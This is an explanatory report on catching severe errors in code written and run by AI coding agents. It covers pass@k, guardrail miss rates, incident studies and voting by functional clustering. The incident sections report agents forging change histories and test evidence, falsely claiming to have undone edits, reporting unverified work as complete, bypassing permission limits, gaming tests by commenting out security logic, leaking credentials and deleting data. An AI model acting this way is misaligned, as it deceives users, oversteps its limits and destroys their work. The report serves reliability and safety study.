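# Catching severe errors in code that language models write and run: voting, retries, rules and gates

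## What a severe error is and where it can be caught

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Source code is text, so these models can write programs, and programmers have used them for this on a large scale since 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code in the editor. A coding agent combines a language model with ordinary software that runs the model's commands on a real machine. Models make mistakes in both settings, and most of these waste a few minutes of somebody's time. A few are severe errors, whose harm is large or hard to undo, such as deleting data, opening a security hole or giving a wrong result that somebody then acts on.

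A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model's own generation that can stop, change or flag its code or commands. Guardrails catch many errors, but it is harder to tell whether they catch the severe ones, because those are rare and often produce no error message. This report covers errors that arise in ordinary use, without an attacker.

### From text to command

A language model generates a program one token at a time, and no part of this process runs the program. A token is a piece of text about the size of a short word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software randomly draws one and appends it to the text. Because of this draw, the same request can produce a different program each time.

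An agent also runs the code that the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, including a shell that runs commands on the user's computer. The model replies with either a tool request or a final message. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message, which may be hundreds of commands later. The main product is often a set of changed files, which the final message only describes.

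In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) trace most of the operational risk of coding agents to this move from suggesting code to executing it. A person can read suggested code before running it, but when an agent runs a wrong command, it has usually taken effect before anyone looks.

### Frequency and severity

If a model leaves out a closing bracket, Python won't run the file and reports the line, so the error does no further damage. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that produced no message. An agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side, and it merged them without specifying which rows belonged together. The merge paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. Anyone who copies a figure from row seven gets a wrong figure that looks right.

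Researchers know far more about errors that stop a program from compiling or running than about quiet errors, which produce no error message, because quiet errors are harder to identify. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven models, of which 52,669 failed to compile and the rest crashed or raised an error when run. They deliberately left out programs with wrong output, since recognizing those requires knowing what somebody intended. Yet quiet errors seem to be more common in whole applications. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) attributes 17.2% of failures to programs that testers could not build or import, and 82.8% to faults that showed up later. Yan and colleagues audited 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero and found that 405 had delivered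 a normal-looking answer.

Silent errors are not always severe, and most of those 405 answers would do no harm outside a benchmark. A severe error can also be noisy, as when a command wipes a directory and then crashes. But a silent error gives nobody a reason to stop. Al Hasan and Biswas grade severity directly, from 1 for a trivial style issue to 5 for immediate, irreversible harm such as deleting 3,000 lines of working code. An agent that comments out security logic to get past a failing test scores 3.

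The standard measure of coding ability has no room for any such scale. It is pass@k, and its usual form comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Pass@1 is the probability that one program drawn from the model passes the task's unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call the program with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, one draws n programs for each problem (n at least as large as k), counts the c programs that pass, and averages over all problems:

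pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They point out that the 70.2% result requires an oracle that already has the tests and picks a program that passes them.

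This formula counts each program as a 0 or a 1, a value that *Beyond pass@k* (2026) writes out explicitly. The program with the missing bracket scores 0, and so does a program that empties a customer table and returns a wrong answer. A program that empties the table but returns the right answer scores 1, unless a test inspects the table. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pass@k alongside a finer measure, AvgPassRatio, which replaces the 0 or 1 with the share of tests passed. AvgPassRatio shows how close a program is to being correct, but it does not measure damage either.

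Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a remedy from safety engineering. They define risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint times the expected severity of a violation, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This is better, but the product can still hide how severe the violations are. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.01. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because, they argue, averaging hides rare catastrophes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern as heavy-tailed severity, in which most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. It is safer to count severe errors separately.

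### Four points at which to catch an error

The earliest chance to catch a severe error is while the model is still generating code. A developer can put prose rules in the prompt, which the model reads but nothing enforces, or have software exclude any token that would break the programming language's grammar. At this point, only the request and the text so far are available. A grammar filter would prevent the missing bracket but not the 25-row table, because a merge without a pairing condition is grammatically valid.

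Once the program is written, ordinary software can examine all of it. A compiler can try to build it, a static analyser can look for known faults without running it, and tests can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Tests give the first chance to observe the program's behaviour, but only on chosen inputs and in a copy of the real system. A script that correctly cleans up a test database may still do damage if it later runs against the live one.

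A hook, a small program that runs automatically before or after an agent's action, can block a command just before it runs. At that point the command is complete, down to the name of the database, and the environment is the real one it will run in. But the hook has to infer the command's effect from its text. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading, is not necessarily read-only, since it may call a function that does something else.

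Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, that works mostly at this third point. It records the size and contents of each table as the agent works and checks the next operation against that record. It rejects the unpaired merge before the 25 rows are created. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". Across 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, the agent they tested it against. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the checks don't account for all of the drop. Among delivered answers, faulty transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while wrong choices of scope or data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A check can detect that a merge lacks a pairing condition, but it can't tell from the tables which years the user meant.

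The last chance is to undo the action after it has run, when its effects can be seen if anyone checks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These proportions are rough because a language model annotated the runs.

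Undoing a change also has strict limits. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. A backup cannot reverse a disclosure, and restoring a file from a snapshot erases whatever a colleague has added since. Few systems support undoing even where it is possible in principle. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments or deletions is rarer still.

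### Miss rate, false alarm rate, residual rate

Any check makes two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of bad programs or actions that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good ones that it blocks. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define both as conditional probabilities and argue that pushing the first down tends to push the second up, or else to cost usefulness. (They work for a guardrail vendor, though the trade-off is familiar from any kind of alarm.) They call the miss rate "residual risk". The residual rate here means something else, namely how often severe errors still occur after all checks have run:

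residual rate = rate of severe errors × miss rate

If one command in 1,000 is severely wrong, 10,000 commands include 10 severe errors. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2% stops 9 of them and lets 1 through, for a residual rate of 1 in 10,000. It also stops about 200 harmless commands. When severe errors are rare, nearly every alarm is false, even with a good check.

The miss rate in the formula has to be the one for severe errors, and published figures most easily mislead on this point. Suppose that of 1,000 faulty programs, 950 crash at once and 50 silently corrupt the accounts. A check that runs each program catches the 950 that crash, so its overall miss rate is 5%, but its miss rate for severe errors is 100%. The residual rate of severe errors is the same as it was without the check.

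The formula also assumes that the model does not try again after a program is blocked. If it retries until a program passes, the share of accepted programs that are bad is higher than the formula gives. With 30% bad attempts, a 10% miss rate and no false alarms, every 100 attempts yield 3 bad and 70 good programs that are accepted, so about 4% of accepted programs are bad.

Two checks in a row that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% only if they fail independently. The second check helps only with errors that the first has missed, and it may miss those same errors too.

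Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 agent actions that a gate should block. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% would let through 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they let through 5.2%. Where one judge missed, the other missed about half the time. Yang could not determine how much of this comes from shared blind spots and how much from some cases being hard. Pairing rules with a judge also did not always work as well. On a third-party collection where every layer missed most cases, such pairs came out only midway between independence and complete overlap.

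Before language models, engineers proposed having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, which improves reliability only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli called the assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and said that experiments could not prove it at the failure rates life-critical software needs.

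### What a check compares against

A check can only call something wrong by comparing it with something else, its source of truth.

| Source of truth | What the check compares | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | outputs on chosen inputs with expected outputs | inputs nobody chose |
| Written rules | the text of code or a command with a list of patterns | dangers missing from the list |
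| Agreement among samples | several programs for one task with each other | errors the samples share |
| A second model | code or a command with that model's reading of its instructions | errors both models make |
| A person | the result with what somebody wanted | haste and fatigue |

The cases below differ mainly in what they use to identify errors. Voting uses agreement, retrying uses tests, static analysis uses written rules about code, hooks use written rules about commands, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model. The study of real incidents relies on people who read the reports.

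Any of these sources can be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to the problems of Chen and colleagues, and measured pass@1 for the same programs fell by up to 19.3%. Rules work poorly on cases their writers did not have in mind. Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that it did not target.

The evidence on second models is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks. This seems more hopeful than Yang's result, but those judges graded finished work against a list of criteria, and low overlap does not mean that their errors were independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two different kinds of review together found 56.7% of planted errors, which is more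 than two reviews of the same kind found, but still missed over 40%.

A person is the only source with direct access to what the user wanted, but also the one that scales worst. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs under a cautious policy, which would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Passing hard cases to a person also makes a check's performance harder to measure. One of Yang's judges answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those answers counted as catches or misses. Yang had no data on what a reviewer would have decided in those cases.

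## What goes wrong in practice: 547 confirmed incidents

When a coding agent damages a project, its user sometimes complains on the product's issue tracker, a public GitHub page for reporting faults. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from such trackers and searched them for reports of real harm in ordinary use. Their catalogue is useful for learning what guardrails have to deal with, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often these incidents happen.

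### From complaints to incidents

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks whose issue trackers held mostly interface bugs and installation problems. That left 13 repositories, including those of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Meta's model Code Llama. Three language models voted on each issue, and 789 candidates remained after the majority vote. The first author and two annotators read these and confirmed 547. They rejected setup errors, feature requests phrased as safety concerns, and bugs with no operational impact.

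The first author listed failure modes from 185 research papers on code-writing models, then labelled 118 issues and added categories that the papers lacked. The finished taxonomy has 33 risk types, and one incident can belong to several. Two annotators trained on 100 issues, then independently labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that trained people can apply the taxonomy consistently, though another team might have come up with a different one.

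Each incident also received a score from 1 to 5 on the severity scale. A 5 means irreversible harm, and a 4 means severe damage that people can repair with extensive manual work. An incident in which an agent forged a project's change history to hide its own errors scored 4. Silent degradation scores 3, and needless rewriting of code scores 2.

This scale mixes how bad an error is with how visible it is. Silent degradation scores 3 by definition, so commenting out a security check rates below "high" even if it opens an exploitable hole. Al Hasan and Biswas give no separate agreement figure for severity, which is hard to grade. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two human annotators chose the same severity level for damage in recorded coding sessions only 71% of the time.

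### What went wrong most often

Of the 547 incidents, 326 (60%) scored 4 or 5, including 150 that scored 5. The most common risk type, with 221 incidents, was constraint violation, in which the agent breaks an explicit instruction. There were 134 incidents of destructive operations and 100 of authorization bypass, in which the agent gets around a permission limit. In 89 incidents, the agent forgot earlier instructions or the state of the project. In 86, it reported doing something without any evidence that it had. Al Hasan and Biswas call this last type deception, but say that the word describes the output and doesn't imply intent.

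The research papers rarely cover the most frequent types of incident. Two of the 185 deal with constraint violations, and none with destructive operations or authorization bypasses. Six deal with invented package names, where a program tries to load a library that doesn't exist. Spracklen and colleagues, whom Al Hasan and Biswas cite, found over 205,000 such names in 576,000 code samples, yet only one of the 547 incidents involved one. This makes sense, because loading a library that doesn't exist normally fails at once and nobody needs to file a complaint. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that counts of papers and counts of incidents are not directly comparable.

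System degradation, a broad label for anything from a crash to a broken build, was the most common consequence, occurring in 411 incidents. Data loss occurred in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48. An incident could have more than one consequence.

Bug fixing and setup or configuration together account for over 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the danger grows with an agent's power to change things, citing the 65.1% of bug-fixing incidents and 68.4% of setup incidents that scored 4 or 5 for severity. But the difference between tasks may be modest, since 60% of all incidents scored that high. For documentation and optimization, they report only that more than half scored 3 or lower, so nearly half could still be severe. Bug fixing may also account for the most incidents simply because people often ask agents to do it. Al Hasan and Biswas concede that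 they can't tell from their data how likely a given task is to fail.

Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. Destructive operations in the two leading tasks add up to 142, more than the 134 in the whole dataset, apparently because one incident can carry both task labels. A separate classification of the agents' actions has 60 cases of forged evidence in bug fixing alone, while the taxonomy has 53 in total. The broad ranking still holds, but small differences between categories mean little.

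The causes are less certain than the harms. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 incidents to agents that put the main task ahead of the user's constraints, and 141 to agents that treated sensitive files like any others. In one of those 141, an agent debugging an authorization error searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a configuration file and put them into a web request, which left them in an outside service's logs. They attribute another 122 incidents to "reward exploitation", in which the agent pursues a visible sign of success, such as a program that compiles, without fixing the fault.

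Issue reports rarely include a record of the agent's internal steps, so these causes are inferences. Some of the evidence is agents' own apologies, such as "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code". The model generates such an apology after the error, and it may not describe the actual cause. The taxonomy includes a category for misleading explanations. Even with session logs, Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in 27% of cases.

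### Two incidents

In September 2025 a developer was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The developer told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." But the agent edited wrangler.toml, the service's configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the edit and that a comparison with the saved version showed no changes, but the changes were still there.

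The agent had also added a library for Amazon's file storage without checking that it worked on Cloudflare Workers. It pushed the code and reported the work as complete before the developer had verified anything. The production system crashed, and the developer had to do an emergency rollback and lost several hours.

Each of these errors needed a different check. A hook with a list of protected files could have blocked the edit to wrangler.toml, but only if someone had first turned the developer's sentence into a rule. A trial run in a copy of the Cloudflare environment would probably have exposed the incompatible library, whereas tests on a laptop might have passed. Catching the false report required someone to run the comparison and read its output.

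The other incident went unnoticed for six months. A developer asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the price tiers or what already existed. It created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicates of other services, and gave no warning. The developer found out from a bill of about $2,400 for something that should have cost roughly $30. Six months of the database alone comes to $2,250, so nearly all the waste came from one choice of price tier.

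Every command in the Azure case was valid and did what it was supposed to do, so tests and static analysis would have found nothing wrong. A price ceiling enforced before the command ran would have stopped it, and a spending alert would have limited the loss. Both stories come from the developers who suffered the damage, and neither includes an independent record of what the agents ran.

### Which check could have seen the error

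Al Hasan and Biswas group their risk types by what the agent harmed. The table regroups the main types by the check that could in principle have detected them. For several types, the choice of check is a matter of judgement. The numbers are incident counts, and one incident can appear in several rows.

| Check | Risk types it could see |
| --- | --- |
| A rule applied before a command or edit runs | destructive operations (134), authorization bypass (100), leaked secrets (44) |
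| A limit on spending, computing power or repeated calls | resource exhaustion (14), oversized infrastructure (2), endless loops (2) |
| A static analyser | insecure coding practices (41) |
| A build or test in a realistic environment | damaged development environment (24), corrupted data (10), invented functions (10), misused functions (9) |
| A comparison of the agent's report with what it did | deception (86), forged evidence (53), false assurance (50), explanations that contradict the code (34) |
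| Knowledge of what the user asked for | constraint violation (221), forgotten context (89), poor design (25) |

The error types that a test or static analyser could detect have 94 labels in total, fewer than half as many as constraint violations alone. Errors that tests catch usually get fixed before anyone files an issue, so the issues people file are largely about errors that existing checks missed. The low count therefore doesn't show that tests are useless.

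The first row looks the most promising, since a command that deletes a database can be read before it runs. But damage can also build up in small steps. In one eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work, which the user reported compromised 23 days of development. A rule that examines one edit at a time could easily allow every edit in such a session.

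Rules can catch only some constraint violations. Software can enforce an instruction like "Don't touch this file". In another incident, the user had asked the agent to keep the existing architecture of a data-collection layer, which no simple pattern can check. The agent rewrote the layer, the program crashed, and the agent then invented a change history to explain the crash.

Tests and static analysers cannot flag a false report of success, because they examine the program, not the agent's message to the user. One agent presented code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious holes that could let an attacker send commands to the database. A static analyser could have found the holes, but the agent's claim gave the user a reason not to run one. Forged evidence is worse, because an invented test log can look exactly like a real one.

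Al Hasan and Biswas propose that tools tie each claim to evidence, such as the log of commands or the list of changed lines. That would work well for a claim like "the tests passed" and less well for "I looked into it and found no problem". They have not built or tested such a system.

It is unclear how often agents make false reports. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) measures false reports more directly. It uses small projects that each offer a correct solution and a shortcut that only looks finished, with a hidden check to show which one the agent took. In 12 runs, most of the 14 agent configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. This is encouraging,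 but zero cases in 12 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The tasks were also short, whereas the worst incidents often happen in long sessions.

### What incident reports leave out

The share of incidents rated high or critical, 60%, is a poor guide to how severe errors are in ordinary use, because mild errors were filtered out at two steps. People file an issue when something has harmed them, and the reviewers then discarded bugs without operational impact.

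All 19 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas cite by number come from the Claude Code tracker. They attribute the concentration of incidents in a few tools to those tools' popularity and busy trackers. This is plausible, but it means that nobody can use the data to compare products. The data also omits incidents that companies dealt with internally.

There is no count of all sessions, so the 547 incidents do not give a rate. Monthly risk labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and then stayed between 99 and 182. Agents may have become more dangerous that summer, or more people may have started using them. Reports of forgotten context fell from 22 in September to 5 the following January. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that newer models can work with more text at once, but the reports do not list model versions consistently enough to confirm this explanation.

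*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts incidents at companies and has the same weaknesses, along with some others. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security software company Cyera, gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports, reviewed the results by hand, and arrived at 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an autonomous system caused harm in production with no attacker involved.

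Cyera's figures are not fully consistent. The text divides 137 cases of real-world damage into 65 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 23 cases of hidden corruption and 19 of financial harm, while the chart shows 69, 30, 29 and 10. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. In both versions, deletions make up about half of the damage cases, while destructive operations occurred in a quarter of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents.

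That difference probably reflects where each team looked. Deleted databases make news, as happened with PocketOS and Replit. Replit's agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, according to the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic cases and almost certainly undercounts damage that leaves no trace. It also covers robotaxis and trading agents. Five of the cases they describe come from the Claude Code tracker, so the two sources aren't fully separate.

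Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise, which they attribute to companies adopting more autonomous tools. But Al Hasan and Biswas's issue-tracker data already showed around a hundred or more risk labels a month by July. Although risk labels are not equivalent to incidents, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the rise in Cyera's count partly reflects publicity.

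Halamish and Tokarev recommend requiring approval for irreversible actions. They say this alone would cover most of the deletions, because in almost all of those cases an agent had access to a shell or repository and no confirmation step. The recommendation is sensible, but how much it would help can't be estimated from their data. That would require knowing how many agents ran without a confirmation step and deleted nothing, and how often users approve a bad command when asked.

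### Severe damage per session

Tang and colleagues provide the missing count of sessions. They collected 20,574 coding sessions from developers' public logs and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 90.50% of these episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions.

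Among Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, 27% scored 5, which means irreversible harm. This is consistent with the result from the session logs, because Al Hasan and Biswas count only complaints serious enough to file, while the session-log study counts every visible objection. The session logs are a much better guide to ordinary use.

Even so, the count of 11 is uncertain. The model's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample. If just 1% of the roughly 14,600 episodes labelled as costing only effort or trust had caused lasting damage, there would be 146 more severe cases. The method also misses any damage that the developer did not mention in the conversation, as in the Azure database case, which would have looked like a successful session.

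The numbers are small, but most of the 11 episodes caused damage beyond the code or the task at hand. Five affected something outside the project, and four affected the project's wider state, such as its change history or a release. Only one was confined to the code or the task, compared with three quarters of the easily reversed damage. In one case an agent rewrote the change history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

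Ratings of whether a session succeeded do not identify such cases. *SWE-chat* (2026), the source of 5,785 of the sessions, used a model to rate success, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. A manual review of the 50 lowest-rated sessions found that in most of them the user had stopped the agent early or the agent had done unrelated work, which made the sessions useless but not harmful.

The logs and the issue trackers contain a fairly similar mix of errors. Constraint violations make up 38.33% of the episodes in the logs and appear in 40.4% of the reported incidents. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became rarer per user message from February 2025 to April 2026, but that constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them, and faulty code a shrinking share. One possible explanation they offer is that training rewards code that passes tests, while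 obedience to a user's constraints is harder to measure.

For now, the main check on these errors is the user. In the 1,504 episodes whose resolution is visible in the log, the agent corrected itself after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and without prompting in only 2.99%. Unprompted correction was more common for malformed commands and wrong paths, at 20.21%, because the shell reports such errors immediately. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers can keep up this supervision as agents take on longer jobs in the background.

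## Voting among sampled programs: functional clustering

Users noticed most of the errors in the coding sessions above. Voting is a way to find such errors without a user. Software has the model write the same program many times and, if most of the versions behave alike, treats their agreement as a sign that they are correct. The danger is that a model can make the same mistake many times.

### Comparing programs by their behaviour

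Voting among sampled programs is based on self-consistency, a method for questions with short answers. If a model works out a sum 20 times and gets 42 in 15 of the attempts, 42 is probably right, because different mistakes usually lead to different numbers. Votes for programs can't be counted by matching their text, because two correct programs are rarely written the same way. One may use a loop where the other uses recursion. Programs that differ by a single character, such as < instead of <=, can also give different results. So the software has to run the programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

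AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, grouped its programs this way before choosing which ones to submit. CodeT (2023) had the model write tests with expected outputs and used them to evaluate the programs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, dropped the expected outputs again, having found that when a program failed a model-written test, the test was often at fault. Their system, FunCoder, splits a task into small functions, samples 11 versions of each, and gives every version a score:

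score(f) = sum, over all other versions g, of the share of inputs on which f and g give the same output

FunCoder keeps the version with the highest score, which makes it a form of best-of-n. On HumanEval, the 164 problems published with Codex, GPT-3.5 solved 78.7% with the splitting alone and 85.4% with this selection added. When Chen and colleagues replaced the score with AlphaCode-style groups, it solved 75.0%, fewer than with no selection. Exact grouping puts two programs that differ on one input into different groups, while FunCoder's score rates them as nearly identical, which may explain the gap. This tolerance of small differences is a drawback for catching severe errors, because a program that goes wrong only on an unusual input loses almost none of its score. FunCoder also returns a program even when its versions barely agree.

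### How functional clustering works

In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) added the option of abstaining, or returning no program. Their method asks a model for n programs and then for m test inputs, without expected outputs. A sandbox runs every program on every input. Programs whose outputs match on all the inputs form a group, and the largest group's share of the n programs is the confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold set by the user, the software returns any program from that group. Otherwise it abstains. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer.

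The method assumes that correct programs behave alike and that faulty ones go wrong in different ways, so they split into small groups. It also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If a task accepts a list in any order, correct programs can end up in different groups.

Suppose the model writes 20 versions of a function that lists invoices more than 30 days overdue. Fourteen are correct, four also include invoices exactly 30 days overdue, and two miscount days across the end of a year. The groups have 14, 4 and 2 members, so the confidence is 14/20, or 0.7. The software returns one of the 14 if the threshold is 0.6, but abstains if it is 0.75, even though most of the programs are correct.

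The result depends on the test inputs. If none of them contains an invoice exactly 30 days overdue, the groups of 14 and 4 merge into a group of 18. The confidence rises to 0.9, and the software has a 4 in 18 chance of returning a faulty program. In general, if two programs differ on a share d of all inputs, then m randomly drawn inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − d)^m. A hundred random inputs miss a difference that affects one input in 1,000 about 90% of the time. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that most real defects affect a larger share of inputs, and their prompt asks the model for edge cases, which should work better than drawing inputs at random. But a severe error can easily be one that appears only in rare cases.

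Suppose the task is to list accounts that nobody has used for a year, so that another script can delete them. Sixteen of the 20 programs count any account with no recorded login as unused, including accounts that customers opened yesterday. These 16 return identical lists, so the confidence is 0.8, higher than for the correct invoice function, and the software returns a faulty program. Adding test inputs would not help, because the 16 would agree on those too, and neither would drawing more samples, since about 80 out of 100 would contain the same mistake.

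### What the statistical guarantee covers

Ravuri and Amarasinghe give a bound on how often luck alone pushes a group over the threshold. Let p be the true probability that the model writes a program with a given behaviour, and t a threshold above p. The chance that this behaviour still makes up a share of at least t among n samples is at most

exp(−n × D), where D = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

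This is a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. With p = 0.4 and t = 0.6, D is 0.081, so the bound is about 1 in 3,300 for 100 samples and about 1 in 5 for 20 samples. The exact probability for 20 samples is 5.7%, so the bound is loose when n is small. Ravuri and Amarasinghe quote about one in a million for 100 samples and a gap of 0.2 between p and t, but that figure holds only when p and t are both close to 0 or both close to 1.

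The bound assumes that the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, and separate requests with the same prompt meet this condition reasonably well. But independent samples can still share the same error, just as most throws of a loaded die can come up six. In the account example, the true probability of the faulty behaviour is around 0.8, already above the threshold, so the bound doesn't apply. The bound limits only the effect of sampling luck, so it can't be used to tell whether the most common program is correct.

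### Error and coverage on LiveCodeBench

Ravuri and Amarasinghe ran their main test on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems with hidden tests. For each problem, they drew 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, both 2024 models, and GPT-4o wrote the test inputs. They treated 7 of the 219 problems as out of scope because these allow several correct outputs, and the figures below are for the other 212.

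| Rule for returning a program | Problems solved | Wrong among returned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One program at random | 35.1% | about 65% |
| Largest group, no abstention | 50.9% | about 49% |
| Looser threshold | 36.8% | under 2% |
| Stricter threshold | 15.6% | 0% |

Voting alone lowered the error from about 65% to 49%. The rest of the drop came from declining to answer problems on which the programs disagreed. The looser threshold left about 63% of problems unanswered, and the stricter one about 84%. For nearly a third of the problems, none of the 100 programs was correct, so abstaining on those lost no correct answers. But the largest group was right on about 108 problems, and the stricter threshold returned only 33 of those answers.

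Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds on the same problems that they report, which partly explains the low error rates. Zero errors in 33 answers also doesn't mean that the true error rate is zero. A few large groups of programs that share a mistake raise the threshold, so the method abstains on many problems that it got right. Without 14 problems on which the models overlooked a constraint, a zero-error threshold would have returned 54 answers instead of 33.

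On HumanEval, with GPT-4o alone, four wrong programs passed the threshold. GPT-4o had misread the task each time, and one clarifying sentence was enough to correct it. One task was to evaluate a list of operators and numbers. Its example, 2 + 3 * 4 − 5 = 9, is correct only if multiplication comes first, but GPT-4o still needed an added sentence about the order of operations to solve it.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's conclusion that the method eliminates random slips is well supported. They also conclude that the remaining errors are misunderstandings of the prompt, which is too narrow, because on LiveCodeBench some large groups of programs had understood the problem but shared an invalid algorithm. Better models may not fix this. At the cut-off where each model solved as many problems as its average single program would, about 10% of GPT-4o's returned answers and 13% of GPT-4.1's were wrong.

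None of these problems can do any damage, so the results don't show whether severe errors fell as much as common ones. They may have fallen less, because a program built on a shared misreading runs without an error message.

### How often programs share errors

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering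 blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with rounded numbers. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, and about half of all faults involved more than one program. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and tests tend to catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If so, testing programs before voting improves each program but makes shared errors a larger proportion of those that remain. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

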